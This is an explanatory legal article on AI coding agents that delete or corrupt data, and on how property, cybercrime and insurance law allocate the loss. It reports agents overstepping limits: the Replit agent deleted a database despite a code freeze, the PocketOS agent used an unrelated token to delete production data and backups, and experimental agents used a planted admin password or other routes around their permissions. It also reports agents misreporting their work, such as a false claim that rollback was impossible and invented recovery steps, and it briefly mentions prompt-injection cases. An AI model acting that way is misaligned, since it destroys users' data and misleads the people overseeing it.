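# When AI agents delete or corrupt data: who bears the loss in property, cybercrime and insurance law

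## What happens when an agent deletes data, and which legal questions follow

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or changing a database. Companies now give agents access to live business data, and some agents have deleted it. In April 2026, a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a software company. A production database is the live database that a business runs on. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) lists this incident among several. The loss may fall on the company that used the agent, its customers, the firm that supplied the agent, or an insurer.

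As of early December 2026, lawyers in the United States, England and the European Union largely apply rules that predate AI agents when those agents delete or corrupt data. Judges developed property law around physical things, legislators wrote computer-crime statutes with human wrongdoers in mind, and insurers drafted cyber policies to cover attacks by outsiders. A deletion by a company's own agent fits poorly into all three, partly because of how agents and databases work.

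### How an agent gets its tools and credentials

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their "capability for autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". Most current agents are built around a large language model, which produces text and cannot delete anything by itself. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle: the model receives a list of available tools and writes a request to use one, the harness returns the result, and the model writes its next request. The tools may include a file editor, a database connection and a shell, which runs almost any command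 the computer accepts. One session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

A harness can stop and ask a person before a risky step, but this check is weak in practice. Zhong and colleagues found that many users approve everything or switch the prompts off rather than answer hundreds of them. So when an agent deletes something, a person has usually set the task and chosen what the agent can access, but often nobody has chosen the deletion. This makes legal rules that depend on intent hard to apply.

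The computer receiving a command checks the credential used, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on the system, and not who is behind the command. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which an agent receives authority. A user can delegate their own, so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or an organisation can issue authority to an identity that belongs to the agent. Coding agents on a developer's own machine generally work the first way, so they can delete whatever the developer could delete. An agent may also find and use a credential that nobody meant it to have, in a file or a database table, as Kaya and colleagues saw in some of their experiments.

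Credentials tend to give an agent more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. Hosting companies' tokens also vary in scope. At Railway, a token can cover a customer's entire account or be limited to a single project, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

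Security agencies regard limiting an agent's access as the main way to reduce this risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, advises organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and lists the deletion of important data among the harms that one wrong decision could cause. For lawyers, the interesting issue is the gap between what the credential technically allowed and what its issuer intended. Authorisation means permission from someone entitled to give it, and a working token is good evidence of permission to do something but much weaker evidence of permission to empty the database.

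### Production and test systems

Software companies normally keep at least two versions of their system. Customers use the production version, while engineers try out changes on a test or "staging" copy, which they routinely wipe and rebuild. An agent with a test task should touch only staging.

Production data may be separated from test data only by a name, a setting or a number. In one of the set-ups that Kaya and colleagues built, production data sat in database 0 of a server and test data in database 1, and every new connection began in database 0. An agent that tried to clear the test data but did not switch databases first therefore emptied production with an ordinary command. The researchers also ran such misdirected clean-ups by script against two safeguards, reduced permissions and a filter that blocks dangerous-looking commands. Neither safeguard stopped them, alone or together,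 because the agent's identity was allowed to run the command. Abdelwahab argues that a human engineer knows what the word "production" implies even where the software interface treats both environments alike, and that an agent may not.

### Deleting, overwriting and corrupting

An agent may delete data, overwrite it (for example, by replacing a real file with a stub or emptying it), or corrupt it, leaving records in place but wrong. For example, it may apply a 10 per cent price rise to all customers when it was meant only for those in one country. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of these 207, 44 per cent involved overwriting and other harmful writes, 39 per cent deletions and 17 per cent leaks of secrets. Because people chose to publish these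 reports, they are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong, but they do suggest that a legal discussion confined to deletion would miss about half of the problem. Corruption can also be harder to reverse than deletion or overwriting. If nobody notices it for a month, restoring the last good copy also loses a month of correct entries.

Deleting data does not harm the machine, which keeps running and can be filled with new data the same afternoon. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitising a storage device as making access to its data infeasible "for a given level of effort", which can be done without damaging the device. The level of effort matters because an ordinary deletion often removes only the entry that points to the data, and a specialist can sometimes recover the contents until they are overwritten. A fire in the server room is legally different because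 it destroys hardware, and nobody doubts that hardware is property or that burning it is physical damage.

### Why backups matter to lawyers

The size of a data loss depends heavily on whether someone had arranged for backups before the agent acted. A paper appointment book is gone if it burns, but an electronic one may exist in four identical copies, and an owner who loses one may only have to fetch another.

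The simplest kind of backup is a snapshot, a copy of all the data at one moment. Railway explains in its documentation that such backups restore to fixed times, so records that customers entered after the last snapshot are missing from the restored database. A more demanding method also archives every change as it happens and can restore the database to any moment within the archived period. Database programs also differ in what they let an operator undo. Kaya and colleagues report that Apache Cassandra, a widely used program, by default takes a snapshot before anyone empties or removes a table. PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite cannot undo a mistake once it is final, unless the operator prepared for it. When the researchers set up the minimum backup described by the makers of each of these four programs, they recovered all of the protected records in their scripted tests.

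A backup offers little protection if the agent can reach it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, describes a case in which production data and its backup were both deleted. The same credential covered both, so "[d]eleting the backup after deleting production required no additional capability." The guide recommends keeping the means of recovery outside everything that the agent's credentials, permissions and connected services can reach. Providers can help by delaying deletions. Railway now holds them for 48 hours, whether they are requested by a person at the dashboard or by a program.

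Up to three separate losses can remain after all this. The first is the cost of restoring the data, which covers engineers' time, any recovery firm's fee, and retyping whatever the last snapshot missed. The second is the income the business loses while its system is down. The third, where no copy survives, is the information itself. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how recovery went, recovery was easy in 31 per cent, took the user substantial effort in 29 per cent, and left some permanent loss in 40 per cent.

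Courts and insurers treat restoration costs, lost income and lost information differently. A restoration bill is much like a repair bill, and invoices document the amount. Lost income is a financial loss, and many courts are reluctant to award it where no physical damage came first. Lost information is hard to price because there is no market for one firm's old customer records. If a competent business would have kept a backup out of the agent's reach and the owner did not, the defendant will argue that most of the loss was avoidable.

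### Whose loss, and which policy

Insurers call a loss first-party if the insured suffers it directly, such as the cost of restoring its own data, and third-party if others suffer it and then claim it from the insured. NAIC's *Cyber Insurance*, a guide for small businesses from the association of US insurance regulators, lists the recovery of lost data and income lost through interruption as first-party, and lawsuits, settlements and payments to affected consumers as third-party. The classification depends on whose policy it is, so if a software company loses records that it keeps for a customer, the loss is third-party under the company's policy and may well be first-party under the customer's.

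Four kinds of business insurance could be relevant. Property insurance pays when the insured's own property suffers direct physical loss or damage, and often for the income lost as a result. General liability insurance pays claims by others for injury or for damage to their tangible property. Cyber insurance pays for losses from computer-related events defined in the policy, typically data breaches, attacks and network interruptions. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance pays customers' claims that a technology product or service failed.

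### Three invented cases

In the following invented example, a company that runs booking software for veterinary clinics gives an agent valid credentials to carry out a test task. Nobody at the company wants any data deleted, and no outsider tricks the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a text that it reads. If an outsider did, there would be a human attacker, and much of the law would work in the ordinary way.

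In Case 1 the agent deletes the company's own production data. Restoring it costs $40,000, and the company loses $60,000 of income before the system is running again. All $100,000 is first-party loss.

Case 2 begins the same way, but the agent also destroys records that the company holds for the clinics. The clinics claim $150,000 from the company, a third-party loss on top of the company's own $100,000 loss. Because the clinics are customers, their contract with the company may specify who bears the clinics' loss.

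In Case 3, the agent enters a stranger's computer system without permission and deletes files that cost $30,000 to restore. The stranger has no contract with the company. This is the smallest loss among the cases but in some ways the most serious event, because the credentials the company issued gave the agent no right to enter anyone else's system.

### The questions in order

Much depends on whether the data is property. Destroying another person's goods is a recognised civil wrong, and the owner can sue without having had a contract with whoever destroyed them. If a database is only information, the clinics in Case 2 and the stranger in Case 3 may need some other basis for their claims. In Case 1, the company's property insurer will raise a similar objection, that the lost data is not property under the policy.

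Another legal question is who owes compensation. The company in Case 1 would seek it from the agent's supplier, or perhaps from the hosting provider that carried out the deletion immediately. The clinics and the stranger would seek it from the company first. Each claimant needs a legal ground, such as a broken promise, a lack of reasonable care or a defective product, and each defendant will argue that someone else could have prevented the loss.

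One legal question is whether anyone committed a crime. In *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, Tucker (2026) notes that the US Department of Justice has long prosecuted hackers who break into company networks, and asks who is responsible when an AI system breaks in. Prosecutors can charge the people or companies behind an agent, but they cannot usefully charge the agent itself. Case 3 looks like hacking to the stranger, but the company's engineers may not have known it was happening. In Cases 1 and 2, the credentials were valid for at least some purposes.

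Another question is whether any insurance policy covers the loss. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* points out that cyber cover often depends on defined terms such as "unauthorized access", while an agent may start with valid credentials and permission to use the system. Companies are also unsure whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker under such wording, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). Coverage also depends on the answers to the earlier questions. If lost data is not tangible property, for example, the company in Case 2 will struggle to get the clinics' $150,000 from its general liability insurer and will have to try its other policies.

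## What the recorded incidents and experiments show

Several people whose data an agent deleted have published step-by-step accounts, and in one case the hosting provider has also published its own. The details matter because a legal claim depends on facts that headlines tend to leave out, such as what the agent had permission to do, who had set it up and who recovered the data. Most of these incidents resemble Case 1 or Case 2. The closest recorded events to Case 3 are security tests in which agents entered outside systems, and these mainly raise questions of cybercrime law.

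### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who sell software as an online service. He was using Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

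The agent could reach this data because Replit then used one database for previewing, testing and production. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway. Its access allowed the deletion but its user's instructions forbade it, so whether the deletion was authorised depends on which of the two counts in law. SaaStr accepted some of the blame for never suspecting that the preview and production databases were the same.

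The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Kaya and colleagues record that this feature restored the data. A user who believed the agent might have started to rebuild the database by hand, and a defendant could later argue that the cost of rebuilding was unnecessary.

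It is hard to tell how much was lost. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* puts the loss at about 100 hours of working time, whereas SaaStr gives that figure for the time spent before the deletion. The rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, so some work may well have been lost that way. heise online also reported that Lemkin would receive compensation, and SFist (2025) reported that he kept using Replit.

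Replit responded by separating the development and production databases, and now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. But if a user and the agent remove a table from the development copy, publishing the application also removes it from production. Because a person takes the last step by publishing, it would be harder to blame the agent's supplier.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

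Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online data courses. Writing as alexeyondata, he gave a timeline of the night of 26 February 2026 and the day after in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was moving another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider that also hosted his course platform. He used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes rented infrastructure according to a written plan and records everything it manages in a "state file". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recommended a separate set-up for the new site, but Grigorev combined it with the course platform's to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

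Grigorev's new computer lacked the state file, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from his old computer, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev let it proceed because it seemed logical to use Terraform to remove what Terraform had built. But the state file now included the live course platform. The command deleted the network, the servers, the automated snapshots and a database holding two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

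Grigorev could see no backup in his AWS account. He bought a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill, and within an hour AWS staff found a snapshot that only they could see. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Without the snapshot, Grigorev expected to lose the records of his older courses permanently.

Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev took more of the blame himself. He wrote in a post, "This incident was my fault", because he had handed destructive commands to the agent, had never fully tested a restore, and had made the database too easy to delete. If he claimed against a supplier, its lawyers would quote that post and the agent's advice to keep the two sites apart.

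### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest early account of the deletion of its data is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for another credential, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and sent the hosting provider, Railway, a single request to delete a storage volume. In nine seconds, the request deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups.

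Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that he had no idea it could also delete storage. According to him, every Railway token had full power over a customer's account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. If Crane is right, Railway sold a dangerous design without a warning, but if Railway is right, Crane chose the wrong type of token from options that Railway had not explained well. A court would have to settle this before it could divide the loss between them.

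The most recent backup that Crane could restore himself was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers whose PocketOS accounts no longer existed.

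Early reports treated the loss as permanent or nearly so. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the harms. Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane and Railway had both confirmed the restoration. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of fire or hardware failure, even for customers who have set up no backups. The remaining loss was an interruption of more than 30 hours, a great deal of staff time and a Saturday of disruption for the rental firms, so a claim valued from Crane's first post would have been far too high.

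Reports also differ on the date. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, gives 24 April. A news article in the same database gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday, and Crane posted that day that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

The "confession" in Crane's title is a text that the agent produced when he asked why it had deleted the volume. It lists the safety rules that the agent had broken and attributes the deletion to a guess that the request would affect only staging. The text is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked for a reason will write a plausible one whether or not it matches what led to the action. The log of commands would be better evidence for a court. In their experiment, Kaya and colleagues don't count an agent's own account as evidence and instead compare the database before and after.

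### Working files, September to November 2026

Agents have also deleted ordinary files on people's own computers. In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that this took just over 100 seconds. *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, gives more detail. The developer was repairing software that analyses past prices of stock options, and he told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well.

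For the last task, the agent had to rebuild a test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that only pointed to the developer's real files elsewhere on the computer. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed these pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. Roughly 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 belonged to the working environment. Git, the program that stores earlier versions of a project, could still list thousands of file names but had lost the contents needed to restore the files. It is unclear how much the developer recovered by other means. The only source is his Reddit post, which has since disappeared from the site. Many of those who replied blamed him for neglecting basic precautions, such as regularly copying the project to another machine.

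On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent as blaming its "own carelessness". Lecture notes, like old customer records, have no market price, so the loss would have been hard to value if no copy had survived.

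### Compensation and claims

The published accounts of these incidents mention no lawsuit, court judgment or insurance payout, and the only compensation they report is Replit's to Lemkin. Crane wrote on 25 April that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but after the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware reported that he and Railway were working together to improve Railway's tools. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the PocketOS deletion to examine which of a company's policies would cover such a loss. Courts have not yet answered that question for an agent's mistake, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about viruses, failed software and hackers.

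Recovery probably explains much of this silence. Once the data is back, the remaining claim covers a day or two of lost income and some overtime, which may not justify the cost of suing. Kaya and colleagues observe that instructions failed to stop the agents at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data each time. But those three victims may have been unusually well placed to recover their data. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, and Grigorev paid for faster support. A small, little-known firm may get a slower answer from its provider, or find that the provider kept no copy.

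### Collections of public reports

The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered include many such lesser-known victims. The researchers sorted them into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated way to cause harm, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where users report faults to developers. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

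The impact figures cover all 207 incidents and exploits. Among cases whose outcome is known, the victims permanently lost everything affected in 23 per cent and part of it in 17 per cent, so 40 per cent involved some permanent loss. That is a much worse outcome than in the well-known cases. However, the 40 per cent covers leaked passwords and keys, which nobody can make secret again, and demonstrations by security researchers, as well as deletions. In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, for instance to system files or the user's personal documents. For Case 2, this means a company cannot assume that only the data connected with the task is at risk.

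In 68 per cent of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21 per cent it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11 per cent it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Most users (83 per cent) noticed the harm at once, but 10 per cent found out later and 8 per cent were still unaware when someone else published the case. An owner who learns of a deletion late may have trouble proving when the loss occurred.

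A larger collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), catalogues 487 events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. It requires a source and a supporting verbatim quotation for each record. The registry separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated harm, where someone showed that harm could happen. The Replit deletion counts as realised. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out a user's data, but this counts only as demonstrated because no customer is known to have suffered from it. The distinction matters in law because a claim for compensation needs a loss.

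| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

The 92 failures with no attacker are closest to the three invented cases. Almost all of them caused real harm, but this does not mean that agents' mistakes are nearly always harmful, because people seldom publish a mistake that a safeguard caught, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The 92 also include other kinds of events, such as physical machines that failed and agents that published something unasked. Still, the registry shows that harm without an attacker is common among the events that people report. This is a problem for companies whose cyber insurance assumes an attacker. It also matters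 for safety testing, because Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests for agents, involved an attacker planting instructions.

Neither collection can show how often agents destroy data, because nobody has published the number of sessions that ended without harm. The results also depend on the mix of sources. Among the 336 registry records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24 per cent involved realised harm, but the share rises to 40 per cent without the records from the ten websites that contributed most. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They also found too little information on financial losses to analyse, so an insurer cannot use the registry to set premiums.

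These reports can still support a narrower legal argument about foreseeability. Since July 2025 at the latest, any company that gives an agent access to production data has been able to read that such agents sometimes delete it, so a defendant will find it hard to argue that a later deletion was unforeseeable.

### An experiment on nine database systems

Public reports don't show how many attempts caused no damage, but an experiment can. Kaya and colleagues registered their hypotheses and thresholds in October 2026, then ran 9,468 main trials in which an agent worked on an invented online shop. They used nine database systems and six small models with openly available weights. They marked every fiftieth record in the production data as protected, and after each trial they checked whether any of them had been deleted or changed without good reason. They counted a loss as permanent only if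 the database's own undo features could not reverse it.

Many of the tasks contained a trap. In one, the agent had to clear the test data so that colleagues could start afresh. In another, it was told that the disk was 95 per cent full and had to free some space. In a third, it had to remove everything from production that was not on a list, and the list left out the backup copy of the orders.

With each system in its standard configuration and no backup prepared, permanent loss ranged from none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra to 15 per cent on MySQL and SQLite. The agents behaved no better on Cassandra, where they destroyed or altered protected records in 62 trials, but its automatic snapshots reversed the damage every time. The researchers added this recovery test after seeing their first results, and ran it within seconds of each mistake, faster than most companies would react.

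In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, only the backup copy of the orders was lost. Most of these came from the tidying task, in which the agent had done what the instruction literally required. An insurer could reasonably ask whether the agent made a mistake or the instruction was badly written. Losing a backup is serious only if the original later fails, but at PocketOS a single request deleted both the live data and the backups. Counting only original records, the loss rate reached 11 per cent on Valkey, where the researchers' own layout made mistakes easier, and was at most 7 per cent on the other systems.

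The researchers repeated the trials with an identity that had limited permissions on eight of the nine systems, leaving out SQLite because it has no user accounts. They set the permissions by following the maker's guidance for seven systems and chose them themselves for Kafka, whose documentation has no ready-made set for such an application. On Valkey and Kafka this removed all loss of original records, because the limited identity could not use the commands that had caused it. On PostgreSQL, 4.9 per cent of trials lost original records with or without the limits. One reason is that agents sometimes found another way to do the same thing. In the disk-space task, an agent that was refused permission to empty or remove a table deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. About half of the PostgreSQL losses came from an instruction that the researchers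 had hidden in a customer-support note, so they resemble an attack more than an accident. A claimant who argues that the company should have restricted its agent would therefore need to show that the restriction would have blocked the command that did the damage.

The researchers also left an administrator's password in a database table, creating a situation similar to that of the PocketOS token. Agents working under the limited identity saw the password in 106 of the main trials and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, they used it to make a change that the task had requested but their own identity could not make. Two of the 24 ended in permanent loss. At least a fifth of all trials that caused damage ended without a usable report of it, mostly because the agent reached its step limit before writing one.

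These percentages do not predict how the agents a company buys will perform. The researchers wrote the tasks to provoke mistakes and used models small enough to run on one laptop, which are far weaker than those in commercial products. A stronger model might avoid many of these errors, although the agent that deleted the PocketOS volume was running what Crane called Anthropic's flagship model. Repeated trials of the same task usually ended the same way, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the MySQL figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 25 per cent. They also disclose that they build a database tool themselves.

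In a separate test, the researchers ran a fixed list of mistakes directly against four database systems without using a model, so the weakness of the models does not affect the results. Without a backup, 17 of 21 mistakes caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on MySQL and on MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup that each maker recommends, none did. This supports a defendant who argues that the owner could have avoided the loss cheaply. But the researchers took each backup just before the mistake, with no new records in between, so the test confirms that the recommended method works but does not show how many hours of entries a business would lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by a mistake also remained after the restoration, and somebody would have to remove it by hand.

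The experiment covers only actions on the database itself. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the agent instead told the cloud provider to delete the storage underneath the database, which also removed the backups that the customer could see.

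## Whether data is property

The storage that agents erased in the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents belonged to cloud providers, although each victim would have called the data on it their own. People who speak of owning data may mean any of four things. The first is the storage device, which is an ordinary physical object. The second is the copy, the particular file or database recorded on that device. The third is the information, for instance that a clinic has booked in a cat for Tuesday, which many people can know at once. The fourth is legal rights connected with the data, such as copyright in a text or a contract under which a host must store it.

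Deleting a database destroys a copy of the data, but the device still works, the information survives wherever another copy exists, and the hosting contract remains in force. A claimant who argues that a deletion destroyed their property therefore usually has to mean the copy, and courts have had the most trouble deciding whether a copy is property.

Whether data is property matters because property law can make a defendant pay without proof of carelessness and without any contract. In English law, the main civil wrong (or "tort") of this kind is conversion, which means dealing with another's property in a way that denies the owner's rights. Nobody chooses the deletion in any of the three invented cases, so a claim that does not depend on fault would help whoever lost the data.

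### The English cases

The leading case is OBG Ltd v Allan, which the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, decided in 2007. A creditor appointed receivers to a pipe-laying company, and both the creditor and the receivers wrongly believed the appointment was valid. The receivers settled the company's contractual claims against its main customer for £400,000. The company's liquidator argued that they had converted those claims and owed their full value, which the trial judge had put much higher than the settlement. The judges held by three to two that conversion protects only tangible things.

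Lord Hoffmann's main reason was that the tort is strict. Anyone who deals with another person's goods as if they were his own is liable "however innocent he may be". English law limits liability for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property, even where the defendant was careless. He thought it would be odd to make people strictly liable for such loss when they had not been careless. He added that Parliament had assumed the tort did not cover "things in action", rights such as debts that can only be enforced through the courts, because the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977 excludes them from its definition of goods. Lady Hale, dissenting, thought that once the law recognises something as property it should also provide a remedy for taking it.

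The Court of Appeal considered a database in Your Response v Datateam in 2014. Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to manage its list of subscribers. When they fell out over fees, Your Response claimed a lien, which is a right to keep a customer's property until the customer pays, as a car repairer can. A lien depends on possession. Pinsent Masons reported that the judges accepted that a firm can control electronic information but held that it cannot possess it, although they saw the benefits of updating the law. Conversion also protects possession, so the decision makes it harder to bring a conversion claim for a deleted database.

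### What the 2025 Act changes

English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, which a person can physically hold, and things in action. Cryptocurrency fits neither group, which left doubt about whether it could be property. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removed that doubt for England and Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025. Under its single operative section, a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither group. The Act creates no new remedy and does not list the things that qualify.

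A dispute over 2,323 bitcoin, worth £160 million or more, soon showed the Act's limits. A husband alleged that his wife had secretly recorded him to learn the 24 words that gave access to the coins, and had then moved them. His lawyers argued that the Act allowed the courts to extend conversion to digital property. In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor*, the High Court judge, Cotter (2026), struck out the conversion claim on 10 March 2026 because *OBG v Allan* bound him. He let other claims go ahead and thought it would offend common understanding if a proven theft left the husband without a remedy. Lewis Silkin's *Cryptoassets conversion and the limits of available remedies* (2026), a law firm's commentary from May, presents the ruling as the current position.

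Those other claims mostly depend on someone having received the asset. A court can order a thief who still has the bitcoin to return it, but an agent that deletes a database leaves nothing to return. The Law Commission, the official body that proposes reforms of English law, had noticed the same gap for cryptocurrency that someone "burns" by sending it to an address nobody can use. It suggested that judges could develop a new tort to fill the gap, borrowing elements of conversion. Cotter left that possibility open but saw no need for a new tort when the coins still existed. A deletion would be a better test case, if the deleted data counted as property.

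### Could an ordinary file qualify?

The Law Commission's consultation paper *Digital Assets* (2022) proposed three tests for a new kind of property. The thing must consist of data in an electronic medium. It must exist independently of any person and of the legal system, unlike a debt, which exists only because the law enforces it. And it must be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it necessarily interferes with another's.

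Bitcoin passes the last test because copying the data does not create a second coin that can be spent. The Commission's provisional view was that ordinary files fail it. The academics Michels and Millard had argued, in an article the Commission discussed, that every copy of a file is a separate object with its own name and location, and that usually only one person at a time can enjoy it. The Commission attributed that exclusivity to the storage device rather than the file. It took the same provisional view of digital records, with a database as the classic example.

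In the Law Commission's final report, *Digital Assets* (2023), 20 of the 35 consultees who answered agreed with the Commission that files did not meet its tests, seven disagreed and eight had mixed views. On whether there should be property rights in files, 17 were opposed and 12 in favour. The Cloud Legal Project, a research group at Queen Mary University of London, argued that passwords and user accounts now let an owner exclude others from a file. The Commission kept to its view of files in general but accepted that someone might design a file that qualifies, and it stopped treating the tests as strict boundaries. Seng and Low's *Data Objects New Things or No Thing More Than Ignis Fatuus* (2024) rejects the analogy with cryptocurrency, arguing that a file and a ledger entry are alike only in being digital.

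Rivalrousness is a sensible test when two people claim the same asset, because a court needs to know whether they can share it. It is less helpful when someone destroys the only copy of a customer database, because the owner has lost the database even if a thousand people could have shared it. For now, though, an English claimant with an ordinary database should assume that the 2025 Act does not help.

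### Suing for the disk instead

A claimant who owns the device may have a better argument. Trespass to goods is a tort of direct interference with goods in someone's possession, and a disk is goods. Clerk & Lindsell, a leading textbook quoted at length in Cotter, takes the view that erasing data on a disk should be capable of being a trespass, because the arrangement of the data is a physical feature of the disk. It adds that a deliberate attempt to manipulate the data over the internet should be treated no differently.

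Cotter called the law here "far from settled and certain". He doubted that the argument could succeed against the wife, who, as he understood the allegations, had copied data from the husband's device without changing it. He still gave the husband seven days to apply to plead the argument properly. An agent's deletion changes the disk, so it fits the textbook argument better than the bitcoin case did. The requirement that the act be "deliberate" is harder to meet. The agent issued the command on purpose in some sense, but the person who started the agent did not want anything deleted, and no English court has decided whether that counts as deliberate.

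### American law

American conversion law, which varies by state, is more generous. In Kremen v Cohen (2003), a fraudster had sent a forged letter to a domain name registrar, which then transferred the name sex.com to him. The original holder won a large judgment against the fraudster but could not collect it, so he sued the registrar. A federal appeals court, applying California law, asked whether the interest could be precisely defined, whether someone could possess or control it exclusively, and whether the claimant had a legitimate claim to do so. The domain name met all three conditions, so the registrar could be liable even though it had acted in good faith. Discussing Kremen in OBG v Allan, Lord Hoffmann called this strict liability "foreign to English law".

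New York's highest court went further in Thyroff v Nationwide (2007) and applied conversion to ordinary electronic records. Thyroff was an insurance agent who kept business and personal information on a computer system leased from Nationwide. He lost access when Nationwide ended the relationship and took the system back. The court held that he could sue for conversion of records that were indistinguishable from printed documents, even though Nationwide owned the equipment that stored them. It left other kinds of virtual information for later cases.

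Later courts have built on these decisions. Cotter's judgment mentions federal courts in Florida and Georgia that accepted claims for conversion of bitcoin, and judges in Canada and New Zealand have reasoned similarly about electronic data. In Henderson v Walker (2019), a New Zealand judge saw "a real difference between digital assets and the information they record" and held that digital files could be converted. Some American states, including Texas, have kept closer to the older rule that intangible rights can be converted only if a document embodies them.

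However, American conversion requires an intention to exercise control over the property. An honest mistake about who owns it, like the registrar's in Kremen, is no defense, but carelessly destroying property is normally negligence rather than conversion. A claimant who relied on Kremen against a company whose agent deleted or corrupted data would have to show that the agent's command counts as the company's intentional act.

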